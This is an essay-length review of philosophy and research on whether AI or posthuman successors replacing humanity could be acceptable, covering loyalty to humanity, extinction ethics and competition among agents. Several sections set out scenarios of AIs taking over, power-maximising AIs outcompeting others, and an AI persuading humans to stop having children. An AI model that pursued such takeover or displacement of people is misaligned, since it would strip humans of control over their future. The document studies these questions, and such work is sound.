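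If partial success is possible, some futures could fall between wonderful and worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues against treating every future as one or the other. It opposes Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, which says that altruists who care equally about all times should aim only to reduce existential risk. It holds that there are other ways to improve the long-term future. On this view, it would be worth trying to improve our successors' values even if we couldn't make them exactly right.

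### Other humans as unsafe heirs

If small differences in values are fatal, other people are dangerous too. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith says that some of his friends would be content with futures that Yudkowsky calls worthless, such as a universe that repeats the best experience forever or life in a machine that supplies perfect illusions. Unless these friends would change their minds on reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

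People with very similar habits may also have very different ultimate goals. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both might give to the same charities all their lives, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might leave it empty. Carlsmith quotes Alexander's comparison with train lines near San Francisco, which run together for several stops and then end on opposite sides of the map.

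MIRI's reasons for distrusting AIs seem to apply to humans too. Soares expects the first AIs to have many competing drives, and their eventual goals to depend on accidents in how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds seem much like this. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, which is presumably also true of people.

By the same reasoning, perhaps a person shouldn't trust her future self either, since reading a book or falling in love may slightly change her values. Carlsmith says this isn't Yudkowsky's view, and he thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But he thinks anyone who trusts other people with the future, and not AIs, should explain why. One possible explanation is that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that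 nobody has yet defended.

One participant in a discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* offers another explanation. He expects his selfish desires to be satisfied almost immediately, leaving the rest of the universe's resources for the welfare of other minds. Carlsmith asks why, if this solves the problem for people, we couldn't give AIs desires that are as easy to satisfy.

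Some people would accept our biological descendants a few million years from now, but those descendants' values will probably differ from ours much more than Carlsmith's differ from his friends'. If small differences in values are enough to make a successor unacceptable, then these descendants are unacceptable too. If they would be acceptable anyway, then so would AIs whose values were no further from ours, and the difficulty is finding out how far a given AI's values are from ours.

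Carlsmith suspects that much of the apparent danger comes from imagining one agent with total power. Humans have never all shared the same values, and we live together partly because laws, rivals and divided governments prevent any of us from remaking the world alone. But he warns that a balance of power among AIs wouldn't protect us if none of them cared about us and we had nothing to offer them.

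A commenter on Carlsmith's essay is more optimistic. He argues that if adding agents with different values to the world were bad for us, population growth would be too. But he doubts that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion, even though he would have a larger share of the power. He thinks the same may be true of AIs, unless they are warlike, stay outside our culture or unite against us. The comparison is fair while AIs are about as capable as we are, which is roughly the case he has in mind, but Carlsmith warns about AIs that hold nearly all the power.

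## The case for loyalty to humanity

Some people would object to successors that had every feature on Alexander's list, just because they weren't human. These people may admit that the successors would be happier or wiser than us, but they want humanity to continue because it is theirs, much as someone might want her home town to survive even if the next town has better schools.

### Importance to us

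The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this attitude in a lecture, which The Daily Princetonian reported in *finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002). In the published version, *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans matter or don't. He argues that people who feel crushed by the size of the universe make the same mistake as people who think it exists for our sake, because both assume that there is a standard of cosmic importance. He thinks that when we put human beings first, we need only claim that they are important to us. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, for example, we send help without asking how clever or self-aware they are.

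Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, considers this a prejudice. He thinks killing a human is usually worse than killing another animal because of mental powers such as self-awareness and rationality, and that we should look for these in each individual. Williams asks why these powers should count if being human doesn't. Perhaps we value them because our own lives depend on them, but we value human beings in much the same way. If the claim is that the universe is simply better for containing such powers, it again relies on the idea of cosmic importance.

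This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace us with something better, since we are the ones who admire wisdom and happiness. A successionist could answer that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and that we don't need a cosmic point of view to see this. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu similarly replies that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* by pointing out that if some reasons don't depend on what we care about, one of them could be a reason to care about humanity. Welfare may therefore still matter despite Williams's argument, but his critics haven't shown that it is the only thing we may care about.

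Williams is less convincing when he attacks the utilitarian idea of an ideal observer, who takes in everyone's suffering equally and so corrects our bias. He says anyone who really took in all that suffering would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would take in all the happiness too. Grau replies that the happiness would be little consolation, and cites Dostoevsky's Alyosha Karamazov, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death. But even if no sane person could bear to be the ideal observer, we can still try to be impartial, just as a judge can weigh two people's injuries fairly without feeling either of them.

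### The visiting aliens

Williams then imagines intelligent aliens coming to Earth. If they want to kill us, he thinks we should defend ourselves. The case is harder if they are kind but disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and want to live closely with us and make the world more disgusting by our standards.

In another version, the aliens are reasonably good-looking, very benevolent and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects some humans to collaborate and others to resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He compares the resisters to people who defend a culture, such as Basque separatists. He thinks we already have the idea of loyalty to our species and use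 it whenever we help someone just because she is human. We seldom have to state it because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

Finally, the aliens might conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. Williams thinks that people who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. For all these people knew, any reluctance they felt could be one more selfish prejudice. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

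Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever decide to remove us, but he thinks we should accept removal if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu says self-interest could justify resistance even if morality didn't. As Grau points out, this avoids the question of whether someone who rejects loyalty to humanity could resist on moral grounds.

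Alexander's answer about his alien fleet is better than either of these, because people can appeal to a right to life without any special loyalty to humanity. To test loyalty itself, we need aliens who violate nobody's rights. Suppose they persuade us, with honest arguments, to stop having children, and then fill the Earth with their own happier offspring. Anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong, even though nobody has suffered, probably cares about humanity as such.

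### The comparison with racism

Critics call this attitude speciesism, and say that "she's human" is no better as a reason than "she's white". Williams replies that when racists have had to justify themselves, they have usually made false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas we treat "she's human" as a reason without any such claim. Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident, because racists could have treated "she's white" as a reason without justifying it. Williams himself admits that, despite the difference, favouring humans could still be a prejudice.

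Williams also points out that oppressed groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals never will. He concludes that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, while a man who thinks that is the only question about women is already prejudiced. But AIs can argue, and a sufficiently advanced one might ask us to justify ourselves. Williams says that anyone who thought of his aliens only as creatures to treat well or badly would have "seriously underestimated the problem". His distinction between speciesism and racism is therefore little help to someone who wants to favour humans over AIs.

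Nina Panickssery's comparison with family is more useful. She says she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't sterilise or kill her family to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She doesn't rely on a definition of moral value that requires biological humans, which she concedes would be hard to justify.

Most moral views allow some partiality. A father who can save only one of two drowning children may save his own without thinking that the other child's life is worth less. The other child's father may do the same. Likewise, humans could favour humanity while accepting that artificial minds matter just as much and might reasonably favour one another.

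Still, an employer who hires only white people does wrong even if he sincerely believes that everyone has equal worth. A preference isn't justified just because it is natural, either. Panickssery says that biology hardwired hers, but many people try to overcome an equally natural urge to hurt their rivals. Partiality seems to be wrong when it denies others something they are entitled to. The father may save his own child from drowning, but he may not take another child's kidney to keep his own alive.

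By this standard, loyalty to humanity is a better reason not to create successors than to mistreat them once they exist. We may decline to build our replacements, since nobody is entitled to be created. But we must not enslave conscious AIs that already exist, and if there were many of them, we might have to share the Earth.

### Enhanced grandchildren and distant descendants

Loyalty to humanity might also count against changing ourselves too much. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement, the kind that would make us posthuman. He defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. A posthuman's life might be excellent for a posthuman, and we could still be right not to want it. For example, a woman who became a thousand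 times more intelligent would gain a great deal, but she might find her oldest friends as limited as toddlers and lose some of what she now lives for.

This could be a good reason for her to refuse, but it is a weaker objection to enhanced grandchildren, because they would never have had the friendships she would lose. They might find her dull, but many grandparents already have that problem with their grandchildren.

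Panickssery is more open to change. She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the one before and endorsed it, and nobody was ever "replaced". She compares this to our own evolution from apes. She contrasts it with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas might be just as admirable as we are, but they wouldn't be the chimps' descendants.

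She even thinks it might be fine to simulate the same evolution very quickly on a computer, if the simulation were accurate and everyone in it lived a full life. She isn't sure whether she would edit her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own remote descendant, but she leans towards doing it if she could reflect on each step. Her loyalty evidently depends more on how the successors come from us than on how much they resemble us.

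If she is right, this may explain why people accept strange descendants but not strange competitors. But natural evolution doesn't meet her conditions very well. No generation of apes endorsed becoming human, and parents have often disapproved of what their children became. Even when each generation approves of the next, a long series of small changes can produce something the first would have hated.

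It is also unclear how family affection could extend so far. A million years is about 40,000 generations, and most people do much less for a second cousin than for a daughter. Perhaps a woman can care about the distant future through her daughter, who will care about her own children, and so on. But one of those descendants might adopt an artificial child and love it just as much, as Shiller hopes people will. This chain of affection could then lead to artificial successors, though not to machines that outcompeted everyone.

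To test whether biology matters, Savulescu imagines that we discover half the people around us are made of silicon. He thinks we wouldn't mind much, and concludes that species membership isn't important. Grau replies that we would go on thinking of these people as human, because in moral thought "human" means the kind of being we live among, not a genetic code. This is plausible, but it makes the boundary harder to draw, since an artificial person who grew up in a human family might then be one of us too.

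### What would count as our extinction

Whether replacement would end humanity depends on what humanity is. Finneron-Burns compares several answers in *‘Humanity’*. The simplest is that humanity is all the living members of *Homo sapiens*. But she mentions a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch and knows nothing of the people before it. The species survives, yet much of what we mean by humanity seems to be missing. This suggests that humanity is partly a shared project that people inherit and continue.

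Another answer is that humanity consists of our abilities, achievements and flourishing, whoever has them. Bostrom similarly defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Finneron-Burns prefers to combine the two answers, so that humanity means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. The table shows what each answer implies.

| What happens | Living members of *Homo sapiens* | Abilities, achievements and flourishing | Flourishing humans with reason and culture |
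|---|---|---|---|
| A few survivors can barely feed themselves | Humanity survives | Extinct | Extinct |
| A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason | Humanity survives | Extinct | Extinct |
| Everyone lives a wretched life under a world tyranny | Humanity survives | Extinct | Extinct |
| Everyone becomes an emulation in a flourishing society | Extinct | Humanity survives | Extinct |
| Flourishing, conscious AIs replace us | Extinct | Humanity survives | Extinct |
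| We evolve into a more capable species | Extinct | Humanity survives | Depends on whether the new species counts as human |

Finneron-Burns appeals to Williams to explain why human bodies should matter. Even if who writes the symphonies has no cosmic importance, it may matter to us that humans do. Finneron-Burns also says it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to die out. That seems too strong, because a person could value humanity in this way and still care about what follows it, just as a woman with no children could be sad that her family was ending and still be glad that her neighbours' children were thriving.

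The last row is awkward for people who accept distant descendants but reject AIs. Finneron-Burns uses "human" to mean *Homo sapiens*, so by her definition slow evolution would end humanity, just as replacement by machines would. She presumes that most scholars who study threats to our survival wouldn't mind this evolution, and takes that as a sign that they don't really care about the species. Someone who does care about it should regret the slow change too, unless they use a broader definition, such as Grau's, or rely on descent, as Panickssery does.

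The fourth row shows that loyalty to people and loyalty to the species can also conflict. If emulation preserved everyone's mind, a man who loved his wife would have good reason to be glad that she was still alive, even though no human bodies remained.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Someone who regrets a peaceful end to humanity must think it can be bad even if nobody suffers. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humans disappear, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it kills people or makes them suffer, but people disagree about whether the state afterwards is bad.

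On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, extinction is only as bad as the process that causes it. If an AI killed eight billion people, that would be the worst possible catastrophe because none could kill more people. But if the AI persuaded everyone not to have children, with good arguments and no coercion, nothing bad would have happened. An instant, painless killing would be bad only if death can harm someone who never feels it coming.

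On *further-loss views*, extinction is also bad because of whatever disappears with us. For a total utilitarian, that is mainly the happiness of everyone who would have lived. Others mourn art or unfinished science, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. People who hold these views would all regret even a voluntary extinction if it left behind an AI with no moral worth. They may disagree about AIs that do have moral worth, since someone who wants the universe to contain happiness or science could be satisfied with such successors. On Bostrom's definition, humanity wouldn't even have gone extinct in that case, though the deaths of eight billion people could still be a catastrophe.

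*Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if there were no humans, but most of them oppose killing anyone. David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, and wants people to stop having children so that humanity dies out. Most pro-extinctionists would therefore condemn an AI that killed us, but think the world was better once we were gone. If the AI had only persuaded us not to have children, they would approve of both the method and the result. However, their reasons for wanting extinction may not support replacing us with machines. Someone who wants us gone to protect the environment would hardly welcome machines that covered the Earth in factories, and someone who thinks that conscious life is mostly suffering has no reason to want conscious successors.

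Loyalty to humanity is a further-loss view on which the further loss is humanity itself, so happier successors can't fully make up for it. An equivalence theorist could oppose peaceful replacement only because of its effects on people alive at the time. Those effects might be serious. Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, says that people who knew they were the last humans might feel a despair that ordinary catastrophes don't cause.

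Vilaça (2026) replies to Torres in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*. He complains that Torres accuses philosophers and bioethicists of neglecting the subject but hasn't properly reviewed what they have written. He also objects to relying on imagined superintelligences. In earlier work, he and Agar warned that "charismatic" threats of this kind can distract us from other ways humanity might die out. This is a fair point about which dangers deserve our attention, but it doesn't undermine the distinctions. Torres is also sceptical that AI will kill everyone, and asks only what would be bad about it if it did.

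Vilaça's last complaint is stronger. Torres calls the ideas in Vilaça's paper with Lavazza "digital eugenics," but the paper proposes artificial successors only as insurance against extinction. Vilaça is right that this is very different from wanting to replace us, and the label obscures the difference.

### What people say about extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two wars, one that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would destroy humanity's whole future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether other people agree, using samples of the British public, the American public and British students (2,507 people).

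Participants compared a world with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people, and one in which it kills everyone. They then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or the one between 80 per cent and everyone. Fewer than a quarter of participants from the British public chose the second difference, as Parfit would have done. People generally thought that we should prevent extinction, but most didn't think that losing the last fifth of humanity was worse than losing the first four-fifths.

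The answers depended heavily on the question. A little under half chose the second difference when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. About three-quarters chose it when survivors would go on to build a utopia. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and think less about the long-term future.

The sterilisation question comes closest to peaceful replacement, because humanity ends without anyone dying early, but no one takes our place. The answers about utopia are similarly hard to interpret, because people who hate to lose a wonderful future may want humans to have it, or may be happy for anyone to have it.

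*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) also studies the public's views, but again the subject is extinction. There is little good evidence about how people view replacement by AI. A useful survey would ask them to compare a human future, a future in which happier artificial minds had peacefully taken over, and an empty Earth. It would also vary whether the artificial minds grew up in human families or won a competition with us.

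Panickssery expects most people to share her preference for humanity's survival. If they do, even replacing humanity painlessly would go against the wishes of most people alive, and a successionist would have to explain why those wishes should count for so little. Surveys therefore matter to arguments that depend on what people want, but they couldn't settle whether loyalty to humanity is justified, since a majority can be wrong.

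## Does competition destroy or produce what is valuable?

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. Doubters usually reason that power wins competitions and differs from goodness, so anyone who trades a little goodness for a little more power becomes more likely to win. If competitors keep making that trade, very little goodness may remain. Carlsmith compares consciousness to holidays in a very demanding job. An employer under enough pressure gives staff only as much time off as keeps them working, and if unconscious workers are cheaper, consciousness might be cut too.

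Carlsmith thinks this reasoning covers several different problems, and that some of them are much easier to solve than others.

### Labour, values and what we value

Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When a mother hires a guard to protect her children at night, the guard supplies the labour, her love directs it, and the children are what she values. The three often go together today, because people mostly work for themselves and their families, but they could be separated. Carlsmith thinks that once machines can do whatever people can, human labour will be uncompetitive in almost every job, and he doesn't expect demand for human priests and poets to make much difference.

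Human values might still be competitive. Everyone could have an AI that earned money, fended off rivals, and gave its owner the proceeds to spend on a garden or a string quartet. Carlsmith finds this arrangement strange, and it assumes that engineers can get AIs to pursue what we want. If that is difficult, people with good values have a disadvantage that AI researchers call an alignment tax. For example, it may be easier to build an AI that maximises clicks than one that makes people's lives go well, because clicks are easier to measure. Carlsmith asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if engineers solved this problem.

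He assumes that a good future needs powerful agents who are trying to make it good. He admits this isn't obvious, since competition might produce good things by accident.

### Races that everyone would rather slow down

Two countries that fear each other may both build huge arsenals, although each would prefer that both had small ones. Carlsmith calls such races negative-sum, because everyone ends up worse off than they could have been.

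In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) describes a race of this kind across space. Colonists send out "seeds", which travel to "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies there and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in their values, that each colony decides for itself, and that nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it.

Suppose a colony can launch *N* seeds, and on average one in *A* survives the journey. The colony then founds *N*/*A* new ones, so if it launches 1,000 seeds and one in ten survives, it founds 100. A colony with that many offspring could instead launch fewer seeds sooner, or send them further at greater risk. Its descendants would still multiply, and they would also pull ahead of everyone else. Other colonies at the front have to do the same or fall behind. This continues until *N*/*A* falls to 1, when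 each colony at the front founds only one other on average, having given up all its spare growth for speed.

Hanson compares the colonization race to a wildfire that burns through the "cosmic commons". He expects colonists to leave vast resources unused behind them, as a wildfire consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Collecting most of a star's light, for example, may take too long to help anyone in the race. A participant in an online discussion of the model pointed out that Hanson doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the race would destroy, and that it could be less than a millionth.

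Colonists might need to use only a small fraction of their resources to travel at nearly the maximum possible speed. Raising a probe's speed from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and shortens the trip by only 0.9 per cent. Going up to 99.99 per cent more than triples the energy again and saves another 0.09 per cent.

They could also spend resources on sending more ships, however, and another participant in the discussion offers a simple model of this. Two rivals each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it spends, so a rival that spends *c* while the other spends *d* ends up with

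(0.5 − *c*) + *c*/(*c* + *d*).

When both spend 0.25, neither can do better by changing its spending. Each keeps a quarter of the first galaxy and wins half of the second, for a total of 0.75. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy and spend nothing, each would have had 1, so the race destroys a quarter of the total. The model assumes that extra spending always wins extra territory, which may be false if the first few ships are enough to hold a galaxy.

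Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about races like these because nobody in them wants the waste. If the rivals can make credible promises, they can all do better, and future technology may make such promises easier. Hanson (2008) also thinks our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, he says, genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete.

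An agreement to limit the race may have to be made early. In Hanson's earlier model, selection changes what the colonists want as well as what they do, until those at the front mainly value whatever keeps them there. The first colonists might all be glad to sign such a treaty, but after enough generations there may be nobody at the front who would want one.

### When good values can't copy the winner

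The second problem would remain even if everyone were excellent at making agreements. Carlsmith explains it using the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which Paul Christiano introduced to discussions of AI in 2019. It holds that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, humans with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain about as much. Influence is flexible if its owners can later use it for whatever they want. The name comes from the mathematics of games, where one can sometimes prove that a player isn't at a disadvantage by showing that she could adopt any winning strategy her opponent had.

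A utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser would need the same energy, factories and defences, so she could do everything her rival does until the end, when she would make happy beings and it would make paperclips. If people with good values began with 90 per cent of the world's resources, they could expect to keep about 90 per cent of the influence. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lose ground to their rivals because they use resources for music and friendship while they are still competing, but agents who put off these pleasures could keep up.

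Power maximisers are a counterexample. Carlsmith first called them "locusts" but later regretted naming them after a pest. They want growth and resources for their own sake, whereas a paperclip maximiser wants resources in order to make something. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would get its owner to the next one 1 per cent faster. The utilitarian wants to fill the galaxy with happy people and the paperclip maximiser with paperclips, so both would gladly agree not to burn it. A power maximiser would burn it to reach the next one sooner. The utilitarian can't copy this strategy without destroying what she is competing for, and she can't bargain with her rival to stop, because burning through galaxies is what it wants to do.

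Whether a bargain is impossible depends on what the power maximiser values. One that wanted to control as many galaxies as possible over all time might accept a treaty that left it with more of them. Carlsmith's argument is strongest for an agent that values growing and consuming as fast as possible, regardless of what it has left afterwards.

Good values could be a disadvantage in other ways. An honest agent can't use a strategy that requires lying. The most effective way to run an economy or an army might involve suffering or tyranny. Humans are frail, so anyone who cares about them has to use resources to protect them. Someone who doesn't mind what her successors value can save the effort of making sure they share her values. Reckless agents may act while more thoughtful ones are still deciding what would be right.

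Another difficulty, raised by a participant in the same online discussion of Hanson's race, is that someone who will credibly threaten to destroy everything can extort concessions from someone who won't. Even if the two negotiate easily and never fight, the cautious one ends up with less. The AI safety thinker Wei Dai doubts that people could recognise all the strategies they would need to copy, since a much cleverer AI might have plans they couldn't understand. Christiano answers that people could have equally clever AIs gathering influence on their behalf. But he worries that some people will give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

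Someone in Carlsmith's audience objected that bad values can have handicaps too. Carlsmith agreed that his argument is slightly unfair, because he can choose the most dangerous competitor from all possible value systems. It would be astonishing if none of them had an advantage over ours, but one that does may never actually appear. His best reason for expecting something like it is that even small steps towards power-seeking may help an agent compete. A firm whose managers begin to care about growth for its own sake, and not only for what it lets them buy, may grow a little faster than other firms. Competition could therefore favour agents who partly resemble a pure power maximiser, even if nobody ever builds one.

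The damage would also depend on whether defence is easier than attack in space. One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that it is, and so expects to lose about 20 per cent of the future's value if nobody restrains power maximisers. He reasons that stars are far apart, so whoever reaches one first can hold it with few resources unless an attacker uses far more. But he concedes that the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge incoming fire. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about war in space, since nobody has fought one.

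### Selection as the maker of human values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the opposite in a December 2025 talk. He points out that plankton remain enormously varied, even though they have lived under harsh Malthusian competition for a very long time in an ocean that is much the same from place to place. If Alexander and others were right that such competition leaves only identical agents that maximise their own reproduction, one best kind of plankton should have replaced all the others.

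He gives several reasons for this. A creature has a limited amount of energy, so it can't be best at everything. Getting better at any one thing usually helps less and less. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it or live on it. Most importantly, when one type becomes common, every other type gains from finding ways to beat it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Side-blotched lizards in California are a well-known example. Orange-throated males seize large territories from blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak into those territories to mate, and blue-throated males guard their mates too closely for the yellow ones to succeed. When one colour becomes common, the colour that beats it gains an advantage, so none of the three takes over.

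This is a good answer to the fear that competition will make everything the same, but it doesn't show that the variety will be worth having. Plankton, for example, are varied, but as far as we know they don't enjoy their lives.

Millidge's second argument is about where our values came from. He thinks affection and friendship evolved because friends help one another survive, and play and curiosity because they help animals learn. Anger and envy lead us to punish cheats and resist anyone who gets too powerful. People later built on these drives to develop more abstract values, such as duty, justice and liberalism, which let large groups work together. Since other mammals seem to have many of the same drives, he doubts that human values are a rare accident and suspects that societies of AIs could develop similar ones.

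Millidge also disagrees with Alexander's view that spare resources leave room for art and kindness. He thinks they mostly allow random drift, and that most random changes lead away from anything we would value.

The two may be describing different stages. Selection could have given our ancestors a love of music, and spare resources could then have let some people spend their lives composing it. Selection can also remove what it has made once conditions change, as it did with the eyes of cave fish. Millidge seems to accept this, because he lists conditions that cooperative values depend on and gives reasons why AIs may not meet them.

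| Condition | Why it favours cooperative values | What might be different among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can join together against a bully | One AI may become stronger than all the rest combined |
| Positive-sum exchange | Both sides gain from dealing fairly | AIs with single, long-term goals may have little to trade |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs may remember more, which would strengthen cooperation |
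| Communication | Agents can make plans and settle disputes | AIs may share thoughts directly, or merge into one agent |
| Possible but punishable cheating | Honesty and loyalty matter because others might deceive us | AIs may read one another's minds, which would leave less need for trust |
| Limited computation | Agents follow rules such as "don't steal" because they can't calculate every case | AIs may calculate exactly when stealing pays |

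The last two rows suggest that cooperation could survive without the values that now support it. A perfectly calculating AI that cared about no one might still never steal, because it always worked out that it would be caught. It would be safe to live alongside as long as it kept reaching that conclusion.

Large differences in power are the most serious problem for humans. Millidge thinks cooperation can survive when one agent is more powerful than any other, as long as it is not more powerful than all the others combined. But as Hendrycks argued, AIs much more capable than us would gain little from treating us well, even if they treated one another fairly.

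Millidge also argues that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Carlsmith worries that the last century or so is a very small sample of the ways people could organise a society, and that some harsher system might do better under different technology. Millidge has argued elsewhere that competition could push AIs away from human interests even if they began with good values, so he claims only that competition could produce something valuable.

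*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that advanced societies gain less and less from extra material resources, and so may have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies, which may be why we see no sign of aliens. Most societies may well lack that incentive, but selection across space depends on the exceptions. If 99 civilisations stay at home and one keeps expanding, that one will occupy nearly everything.

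### Farmers and foragers

The spread of farming is one of the few cases where we can see one way of life outcompete another and also learn something about how the winners lived. From about 8,500 years ago, farmers of Anatolian ancestry spread across most of Europe and eventually replaced or absorbed the hunter-gatherers there.

Early farmers seem to have been less healthy than the foragers before them. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric European skeletons with the heights predicted by their DNA, to allow for the possibility that the farmers simply came from a shorter population. After this adjustment, the early farmers were still about 3.8 centimetres shorter on average than the earlier foragers. Childhood hunger and disease stunt growth, so the farmers probably had harder childhoods.

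Farmers could still win because a field feeds more people than the same area of forest, and because settled women can have children closer together. Suppose a valley can support either 100 healthy foragers or 1,000 farmers who are often ill. The farmers will usually win a fight over the valley, and they will outnumber the foragers even if nobody fights. This can happen even if neither group thinks farming gives people better lives.

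This is fairly strong evidence that competition can spread a worse way of life, at least for a long time. It isn't conclusive, because height measures only one part of well-being, and farmers may have valued things that leave no trace in their bones. Farming also didn't remove love, music or consciousness. Among the same skeletons, height relative to what genes would predict recovered over the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages, and farming eventually made possible today's cities, books and medicine. But the first farmers didn't live to enjoy any of this, and a harsh but successful way of life won't necessarily lead to a better one.

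### Cooperation in games and among language models

A game called the prisoner's dilemma supports Millidge's claim that cooperation wins. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

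Repetition can change this. Suppose your opponent plays "tit for tat", cooperating first and then copying your last move. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another round each time, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Always cooperating earns you about 30 points, while always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or about 14. But if the chance of another round is only 25 per cent, cooperating earns about 4 points and defecting about 5.3. Cooperating therefore earns more when the players are likely to meet again.

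Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of repeated games. Tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, won. After Axelrod published the results, it also won a second tournament with 62 entries. Researchers later found that tit for tat does badly when players sometimes make mistakes, because one accidental defection can start a long run of retaliation. More forgiving strategies can do better in those conditions.

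These results depend on the weaker player being able to retaliate. If a strong player could take 5 points every round and ignore the response, it would have no reason to cooperate. The games therefore support Millidge's conditions, especially roughly equal power.

In a similar experiment in 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had twelve language model agents play a game in which one agent could give resources to another, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others, so generous agents could earn a good reputation. The game ran for ten generations. After each one, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies.

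The results varied greatly between models. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative and ended up much richer than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than those of GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, the Claude societies did better still, but the other two gained nothing. Even societies of the same model sometimes turned out very differently from one run to the next.

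In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pitting models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against classic strategies such as tit for tat. They varied how likely each game was to end after each round and collected nearly 32,000 written explanations of the models' moves. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's kept cooperating even in hostile conditions, where they did very badly as a result. Anthropic's were the most forgiving.

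Both experiments suggest that competition among AIs could lead to cooperation or make it collapse, depending on the rules and on what the agents are like at the start. They don't show what selection alone would produce, because companies had already trained these models to be helpful. The games are also short, and agents earn points for behaviour that the experimenters chose to reward, so a model that learns to give generously may do so only because it earns points.

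A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that competition rewards goodness, since firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to whoever has money, so if most of it belonged to unconscious machines that wanted staples and paperclips, the market would efficiently supply those.

### Which good things help their owners win?

How bad a world of power maximisers would be depends on how closely the things we value are tied to power. Carlsmith thinks people may be too quick to imagine such a world as mindless goo. Power maximisers would probably have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit other clever agents. They would keep becoming more intelligent and learning more about the universe.

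Consciousness might survive in this world if any mind that is intelligent enough and can model itself must be conscious. Carlsmith considers this an open question. An agent seems to need some kind of self-knowledge to predict what it will do next, notice its own mistakes and bargain with others who are modelling it. But a machine could perhaps keep accurate records of its own states without feeling anything. Of everything we value, consciousness may have the best chance of surviving, because nobody has shown that a mind can do all this without it.

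Pleasure is less secure. Power maximisers might feel good when they achieved their goals, but by the same reasoning they might feel bad when they failed, and competition gives them no reason to arrange for more successes than failures. In Hanson's race, only one seed from each colony at the front survives to found another. If the seeds could feel, most might experience something like starvation before they died. Wild animals may already be in this position, since many species produce thousands of young for every one that lives to breed.

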